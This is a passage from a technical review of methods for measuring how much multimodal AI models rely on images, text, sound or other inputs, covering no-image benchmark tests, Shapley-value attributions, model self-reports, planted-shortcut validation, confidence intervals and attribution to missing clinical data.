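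The corresponding ratios are 0.45 and 0.46, close to Gemini 3 Pro's 0.47 on MicroVQA. Yet one paper presents such results as evidence that its questions need images, and the other as evidence that benchmark questions don't. Correcting for guessing makes the Korean result look stronger. About 82% of the full benchmark's questions are single-answer multiple choice. If they have four options each and the subset has a similar mix, guessing would score about 20%, the same as Gemini 3 Flash without images.

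The choice of questions also affects the result. Discarding the questions that earlier models answered correctly removed many that could be answered from the text alone, but some remained. Lee and colleagues examined 60 questions that GPT-5 mini answered correctly without the image and found that some contained the decisive information in their text, while others could be answered by eliminating unlikely options.

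In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) found even larger drops. They took 540 images from 21 existing benchmarks and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions about each, one of them from the image alone. Without images, six open models answered 1–9% of all questions correctly. On the original questions, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy fell from 69.3% to 8.7%, a ratio of 0.13. They didn't run this test on the proprietary models because of the cost.

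The new questions have no answer options, so guessing adds very little to the score, which probably explains much of the contrast with the mirage scores. One of the 21 sources is AI2D, the diagram test on which language models did well in *MMGist* without seeing the diagrams. Asking for a free answer instead of a choice could make some easily guessed questions require the image, even with the same picture and model.

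Singla and colleagues also trained a smaller Qwen model with rewards for correct, properly formatted answers. Its accuracy on questions written from the image alone rose from 21.5% to 39.3%, which they interpret as less reliance on text. But accuracy with images could also have risen because the model became better at reasoning or at formatting its answers. Repeating the no-image test on the trained model would show how much of the gain depends on the images.

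### Speech and music

*Dr. SHAP-AV* compared six models that recognise speech from sound and lip movements, using clear recordings. Removing the video hardly changed their word error rates, while removing the sound raised the error rates of most models by a factor of ten to a hundred.

The four models trained only on sound and video together failed almost completely without sound. The other two, which were also trained to lip-read from silent video, did noticeably better. Part of the sound's measured importance therefore comes from the four models' lack of training on silent video, not from limits on what lip movements can convey.

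The paper then uses Shapley values to measure how the balance changes with noise. For every word or part of a word that a model produces, the paper hides different combinations of sound and video features by setting them to zero and records the log-probability of that output. It samples 2,000 combinations and converts the Shapley values into shares, as MM-SHAP does. This method requires access to the model's probabilities and encoded inputs, so it can't be used with a service that returns only text.

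The models relied more on the video as the noise increased. But even when the noise was ten times as powerful as the speech, the sound's share was 38–46%. *Dr. SHAP-AV* interprets this as a persistent bias towards sound, since the video should be far more useful under those conditions.

That interpretation is plausible, but the shares come from absolute values, so the sound's share would also rise if noise pushed the model towards the wrong word. Comparing word error rates with and without the noisy sound would show whether it helps or hurts the model's accuracy.

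Within a sentence, Whisper-Flamingo and Omni-AVSR relied more on sound as the transcript grew, while AV-HuBERT kept a steady balance. At the same noise level, the difficulty of a recording had little effect on the balance between modalities. Morais and colleagues applied Shapley values to language models that interpret music, where the two modalities are the recording and the text of the question.

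### Asking models what they rely on

Asking a model which input it used would be simpler. Javadov and colleagues tested whether ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 (both from mid-2026), describe their use of inputs accurately. They gave each model one of two inputs and asked it to answer, to predict its answer with both inputs, and to say whether the input it had was sufficient. They then supplied both inputs and compared the answers.

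The table shows how often the models predicted a change and how often their answers changed. Each figure is the median over the ten models and the two choices of missing input.

| Task | Predicted change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Film genres from a plot summary and a poster | 9.6% | 70.1% |
| Whether a function is even or odd, from a formula and a graph | 0.0% | 7.4% |
| Maximum flow through a network, from text and a diagram | 0.0% | 34.4% |
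| Driving questions from two sets of three cameras | 1.8% | 28.7% |

Answers changed more often than predicted in 78 of 80 combinations of model, task and missing input, and in the other two no answers changed. The size of the gap depends partly on how changes were counted and how the prompt was worded. A film can have several genres, and adding or dropping one counted as a change, but a more lenient rule lowered the actual rate of change only to 62.9%. The prompt also said that repeating an answer was normal if the missing input would add nothing. In two models, removing that hint raised the median predicted change for films from 10.3% to 32.0%, still far below the actual rate.

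In the function and network tasks, both inputs contain the same information, so a model could reasonably predict that its answer would not change. The answers changed because the models read one format better than the other, which their predictions did not account for.

The models rarely flagged an input as insufficient. For films, they did so in only 13.9% of the cases in which the second input changed their answer. Answers changed in 77.6% of the flagged cases, compared with about 70% of all cases, so a flag did little to predict a change.

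Models also gave inaccurate accounts of answers based on both inputs. For films, they reported in 14.3% of cases that neither input alone would have led to the same answer, but this was true in 38.0% of cases when the researchers removed inputs. They reported in 48.8% of cases that the plot summary alone would have been enough, but it was enough in 25.5% when tested.

Self-reports located the evidence more accurately than removal did. For the driving questions, annotators had marked which cameras showed the information needed for the answer. When a model's statement named a single set of cameras, it was the marked set 97.3% of the time, compared with 86.9% when removal identified a single set. There were only 55 questions, but the result suggests that a model can identify where the relevant evidence is without being able to report what its own answer depends on.

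Asking for a self-report also lowered the open models' performance by a median of 3.6 points and changed some answers even when the inputs stayed the same. Javadov and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with the same prompt on both sides, and the gap between predicted and actual changes remained.

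## Checking a score before relying on it

Nobody knows the true importance of a modality to a real model, so an analyst can't check a score against the correct answer. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), which concerns maps of important image regions, illustrates this with a classifier that recognises birds. An outline of the bird is not necessarily the correct map, because the classifier may also use the background. If it does, a map that highlights only the bird would look convincing but misrepresent the model.

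Some tests are also too easy to pass because they repeat the measurement that produced the score. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes infidelity, the average squared difference between the output change the scores predict and the actual change when the input is altered. Suppose replacing a patient's X-ray with zeros lowers the output by 0.3, so the X-ray's score is 0.3. Replacing the same X-ray with zeros again to test the score gives an error of zero. If replacing another patient's X-ray with zeros lowers the output by only 0.1, the same score has a squared error of 0.04.

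Another test checks whether the scores add up to the total change in output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that some methods pass automatically because their scores add up by definition. Running every test on random scores is also useful, because *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) found that existing tests based on altering images were often poor at distinguishing valid maps from random ones.

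### Models built to depend on one modality

An analyst can train a model whose more important modality is known in advance. In *Which Modality Decides?*, Hasić and colleagues paired images of handwritten digits with text records that each contained an unrelated number. One classifier learned to name the digit, which required only the image, and reached 95.4% accuracy. Another learned to name the number, which required only the text, and reached 100%.

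The researchers used these classifiers to test their own method, Counterfactual Modality Attribution (CMA), which looks for realistic replacements that change a prediction:

1. Two diffusion models, which learn to restore corrupted data, propose edits to the image and the text.
2. The search favours edits that lower the classifier's probability for its original answer.
3. It accepts a replacement if the answer changes and the new answer survives several slight random reconstructions of the image.
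4. It keeps a few accepted replacements, preferring small edits, and averages the results over them.

CMA then runs the classifier on the four combinations of original and replaced inputs. Let $v(S)$ be the log-odds of the original answer, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, when the modalities in $S$ keep their original content. With $I$ for the image and $T$ for the text, the separate terms are

$$\Phi_I = v(\{I\}) - v(\varnothing), \qquad \Phi_T = v(\{T\}) - v(\varnothing),$$
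$$\Phi_{IT} = v(\{I,T\}) - v(\{I\}) - v(\{T\}) + v(\varnothing).$$

For example, suppose the log-odds are 3 for the original pair, 2.5 with only the text replaced, −1 with only the image replaced and −2 with both replaced. The image term is 4.5, the text term is 1 and the interaction is −0.5, which add up to the total change of 5. Dividing each term's absolute value by the sum of all three absolute values gives shares of 75%, 17% and 8%.

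The terms depend on which replacements the search finds. If a replacement changes only the text, the image is the same in all four combinations, so the image's term is zero. When a model needs both inputs, editing either one can be enough to change the answer, and the whole effect could be attributed to whichever one the search edits. Hasić and colleagues acknowledge that their search guides text edits more directly than image edits, which can affect the replacements it finds.

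The evaluation compared CMA with six other methods on 100 inputs per classifier. Input×Gradient multiplies each input value by the slope of the model's output with respect to that value. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values from partly hidden inputs, and EAGLE looks for image regions that are sufficient or necessary for an answer. MM-SHAP adds up Shapley values for words and patches, while InterSHAP removes whole modalities and separates out their interaction. The "correct" columns show how often each method ranked the right modality first.

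| Method | Image classifier: image share | Image classifier: correct | Text classifier: text share | Text classifier: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | 83.9% | 94.3% | 22.7% | 12.0% |
| KernelSHAP | 63.1% | 99.7% | 48.4% | 40.0% |
| MM-SHAP | 45.0% | 28.0% | 64.6% | 97.0% |
| EAGLE | 55.9% | 67.7% | 69.3% | 93.7% |
| MULTIVIZ | 51.7% | 57.3% | 73.5% | 100% |
| InterSHAP | 91.2% | 100% | 91.9% | 100% |
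| CMA | 87.7% | 100% | 88.5% | 100% |

A method that always chose the text would be correct for 0% of inputs on the first classifier and 100% on the second. MM-SHAP's scores were fairly close to these, while Input×Gradient chose the image for most inputs on both classifiers. Input×Gradient would therefore have looked reliable in a test with only the first classifier, and MM-SHAP in a test with only the second.

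The paper doesn't explain these failures. One possible cause is that small values add up in modalities with many features, which *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) also notes for Shapley values. When a method sums absolute values, random errors can't cancel out, so even an unused modality gets a share. InterSHAP and CMA avoid this problem by replacing whole modalities.

This comparison comes from the paper that introduced CMA, which used classifiers with planted dependence. The digit and the number were independent, so the test doesn't show how any of the methods handles redundancy.

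It also can't show whether the shares are the right size. If the image classifier ignored the text, CMA's text and interaction terms would be exactly zero. Together they received 12%, so the text must have affected the classifier's output, even though it was useless for the task. Such an effect can occur without changing any answers. For example, raising an answer's probability from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.3 to the log-odds.

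For the image classifier, SHAPE, which scores a whole dataset, assigned only 10.0% to the image and 87.8% to the interaction. Perhaps the classifier could not identify the digit when the text was missing because it had never been trained on inputs without text.

### Planted shortcuts

Researchers can also plant a shortcut in the training data and check whether a score detects it. They first have to confirm, without using the score, that the model learned the shortcut. *GridVQA-X* (2026) confirmed this for a model trained on questions about pictures in which a shortcut in one modality gave away the answer. The model answered 100% of such questions correctly, but only 49% of questions where the shortcut no longer worked. It still answered every question about objects' attributes correctly, so the failure was specific to questions about how objects were arranged.

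Hasić and colleagues planted three shortcuts. A small mark in the corner of 2% of the digit images indicated a zero, and a line naming a site revealed the label in 2% of the text records. In the Open-I collection of chest X-rays and reports, a hospital marker on 6% of the images indicated "abnormal". When the other evidence contradicted the shortcut, the classifiers followed the shortcut in 83%, 77% and 97% of cases, respectively. They tested the attribution methods only on those cases.

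On the X-rays, the image's average share under CMA was 18.8% without the marker and 77.7% with it. CMA flags a prediction as suspicious if its three signed terms are unusual compared with those of a reference group. Its AUC for separating shortcut cases from ordinary ones was 0.987 on the digits and 1.000 on the X-rays. InterSHAP did about as well (0.985 and 1.000), while MM-SHAP did worse than guessing (0.438 and 0.360).

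These results come from at most 15 digit inputs or 10 X-ray cases per group. The approach also requires the shortcut to be rare, because a shortcut that affects most predictions would look normal.

CMA's main advantage over InterSHAP is that its edits show where the shortcut is. The overlap between the edited region and the planted mark (their shared area divided by their combined area) was 0.97 for digits and 0.84 for X-rays, compared with 0.56 and 0.15 for the best competing methods. However, generating the edits takes 45–71 seconds per input.

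### Gradual corruption

If a score measures how much a model relies on a modality, making that modality less informative should usually change the score. When Hasić and colleagues corrupted the image or the text in steps of 10%, CMA's attribution shifted towards the intact modality.

This is weak evidence that the score is correct, because the end of the curve follows from the score's definition. Once the image is completely blank, the "original" and "replaced" images are identical. Then $v(\{I,T\}) = v(\{T\})$ and $v(\{I\}) = v(\varnothing)$, so the image and interaction terms are zero for any model. The text gets 100% of the attribution if its own term is nonzero, even if the model barely responds to the text. The paper says that the test shows sensitivity to corruption but does not establish faithfulness.

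Comparing the curve with an independent measure, such as accuracy at each level of corruption, would be more informative. The type of corruption also matters. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) measured how quickly models' accuracy fell as corruption severity rose to 70%. Text corruption lowered accuracy steadily. For images and sound, most of the damage came from a few types, such as adding noise or muting the audio, so the damage looked mild when averaged over all types.

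### Agreement between methods

Two methods can agree because they share a flaw. Suppose both replace laboratory values with zeros, which the model treats as signs of severe illness. Both may then give the values a high score, even if one measures a single drop in performance and the other computes a Shapley value. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) similarly warns that an evaluation test can favour explanation methods that work the same way as the test.

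In the *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark*, single-modality drops and Shapley values both rank text as the most important input. Both use accuracies measured on the same replaced inputs, so their agreement doesn't show that the replacements were suitable. The two measures differ more on sound, which has a negative Shapley value in seven of ten models. The paper concludes that sound is harmful in most models. However, models get credit for declining to answer, and a correct sound could encourage them to answer, which may explain part of the effect.

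Agreement between methods is more convincing when they have less in common. *CERD* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that diagnoses brain disorders by adding up weighted predictions from separate branches, each of which reads one modality, a pair or all of them. The model's contribution scores come from these weights, so computing them doesn't require removing a modality. The rankings largely agreed with Shapley values from separately trained classifiers. This is good evidence that the top-ranked modalities are informative, but weaker evidence about how much CERD relies on them, because equally accurate models can rely on different modalities.

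Disagreement doesn't prove that either score is wrong, since methods such as shuffling and refitting answer different questions.

### Repetition across seeds and retrained models

A measure of spread is useful only if readers know what varied. CMA's image share of 87.7% on the image classifier has a standard deviation of 0.6 points over three random seeds, but the seeds changed only the search for replacements, not the classifier. Bai and colleagues similarly state that the spread of their Shapley values describes differences between test examples, not between training runs.

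For a model already in use, the analyst should repeat the random replacements and estimate how much the score depends on the choice of test examples. A claim about a task or a type of model also requires retraining the model and scoring it again, because if the ranking of modalities changes between equally accurate models, it describes only those individual models.

### Intervals and significance tests

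For a fixed model, an analyst can calculate a simple interval from the change in each test example. Suppose removing the X-rays makes 30 of 500 patients' correct answers wrong and 20 wrong answers correct. The accuracy score is 10/500 = 0.02. The changes have a standard deviation of about 0.32, so the 95% interval is

$$0.02 \pm 1.96 \times \frac{0.32}{\sqrt{500}},$$

or about −0.01 to 0.05. The data are compatible with a small benefit or none.

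Zhao and Williamson compare an interval of this kind, for an ensemble of fitted models, with an interval for informativeness. The two intervals agree, as the scores themselves do, if the fitted models come close enough to the best possible ones, but this result excludes modalities that add nothing. For those modalities, the difference between the losses with and without the modality shrinks as the models improve, so the usual formula can become unreliable when the analyst wants to know whether the score is zero.

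*Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* estimates a range for a modality's Shapley value in a new patient. The method trains a predictor for every combination of modalities on half of the data. On the other half, it computes each patient's Shapley values from how much the modalities reduce the loss, then estimates how the upper and lower percentiles of these values vary with the patients' characteristics. A wide interval can mean that the modality helps similar patients by very different amounts, so more data would not necessarily narrow it. The predictors stay fixed, so the interval doesn't show how much the values would change if the predictors were retrained.

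The paper also tests the importance of three types of brain scan in 12 subgroups of an Alzheimer's dataset. The p-value for MRI was 0.0002 for women and 1.00 for men. The test is one-sided, so a value of 1.00 means the estimated contribution was clearly negative, not that it was close to zero. Some p-values are implausibly small, such as $8.9 \times 10^{-15}$ for amyloid scans in one genetic group. The test counts many points on one fitted curve as separate observations and doesn't account for uncertainty in the curve, which probably makes the results look too certain.

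Jin, Wu and Li (2026), in *Inference on the Significance of Modalities in Multimodal Generalized Linear Models*, test a whole modality in linear, logistic and similar regression models. They fit the model with and without modality $m$ and compute

$$\hat H_m = \frac{2}{n}\big(\log L_{\text{full}} - \log L_{-m}\big),$$

where $n$ is the number of examples and $L$ is the likelihood, which measures how well a model fits the data. If the modality adds nothing, $n\hat H_m$ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution. Its degrees of freedom equal the number of the modality's variables that remain after an initial screening.

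For example, if $n = 300$ and $\hat H_m = 0.05$, the test statistic is 15. The p-value is 0.01 if the modality has five remaining variables and 0.13 if it has ten, because more variables can fit more noise. The test measures what the modality adds to a refitted regression model, not how much a neural network relies on it.

Shares can be especially unreliable when the total effect is small. Suppose the image's effect is 0.02 and the text's is 0.01, and each could be off by 0.01 in either direction. The image's share is 67%, but it could be anywhere from 33% to 100%. If the effects were 2 and 1 with the same errors, the share would stay between 66% and 67%.

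### Explanations for patients with missing data

A score can also give credit to a test that the patient never had. Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, studied 307 people with mild cognitive impairment and complete data. The models predicted who would develop Alzheimer's dementia within three years. Kamalov hid every combination of four modalities (MRI, amyloid scans, spinal-fluid markers and a genetic test) and computed Shapley values for all six modalities. Cognitive tests and demographic data always remained available. If $A$ is the set of missing modalities and $\phi_k$ the Shapley value of modality $k$, the share of credit that goes to missing evidence is

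$$\frac{\sum_{k \in A} |\phi_k|}{\sum_k |\phi_k|}.$$

Kamalov calls this phantom attribution. The table shows its average for five ways of handling missing data. Computing a Shapley value also requires reference values for the modalities not yet in a combination. Kamalov used either average values or values from a sample of other patients.

| Handling of missing data | Reference: average values | Reference: other patients |
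|---|---|---|
| Average values | 0.0% | 17.8% |
| Several plausible values | 20.7% | 22.6% |
| Average values and a "missing" flag | 11.8% | 11.7% |
| Learned placeholder | 19.7% | 13.5% |
| Omission | 19.0% | 13.1% |

The zero in the first row is guaranteed because the replacement for the missing modality is identical to the reference, so exchanging them changes nothing. With other patients as the reference, missing modalities received 12–23% of the credit on average and 28–45% when all four were missing. The models' AUCs were all between 0.881 and 0.897, so their predictive performance gave little sign of these differences.

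Phantom attribution is not always a fault in the model. Suppose the risk of dementia is 0.6 after a positive amyloid scan and 0.1 after a negative one, and half of all patients test positive. A patient with poor memory has an 80% chance of a positive scan, so the best prediction without the scan is 0.5. Drawing the scan result from a random patient instead gives an average prediction of 0.35. The Shapley calculation splits the 0.15 difference equally between the memory test and the missing scan, even though the model made the best possible prediction. Kamalov also acknowledges that the measure can't separate credit for invented values from credit for a test being missing.

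These attributions can affect what clinicians read. Four language models turned the scores into 51,200 reports. Across the three open models, the reports acknowledged missing modalities in 48% of cases when the prompt did not name them and in 88% when it did. Naming them also reduced the share of claims that cited missing evidence from 2.1% to 0.1%.

The reports were less reliable about which test to order next. Kamalov restored each hidden test and checked whether the predicted probability moved by at least 0.10. The open models' initial statements about whether a test would matter were correct in only 27–41% of cases. After an automatic check against these results and up to three rounds of revision, accuracy rose to 69%, and to 99.9% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. These figures measure whether a report describes the prediction model correctly, not whether the test would help the patient.

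Higher phantom attribution was also associated with more claims based on missing evidence. The odds of such a claim were twice as high at 100% phantom attribution as at 0%, so an increase of 10 percentage points corresponds to odds only about 7% higher.

### What to report with a score

A report of a modality importance score should state:

- whether the score measures reliance or informativeness, and for which model and dataset;
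- how the analyst removed each modality, including the exact replacement or reference values;
- which behaviour the score measures, with the original results and the results after removal;
- how the analyst combined the results, including the number of parts in each modality and any interaction;
- the signed effects in their original units, alongside any shares;
- an interval, and whether it covers test examples, random replacements or retrained models;
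- how the method performed on models with a known dependence, and whether a different removal method changed the ranking;
- which inputs were missing from the original data, and how the model handled them.
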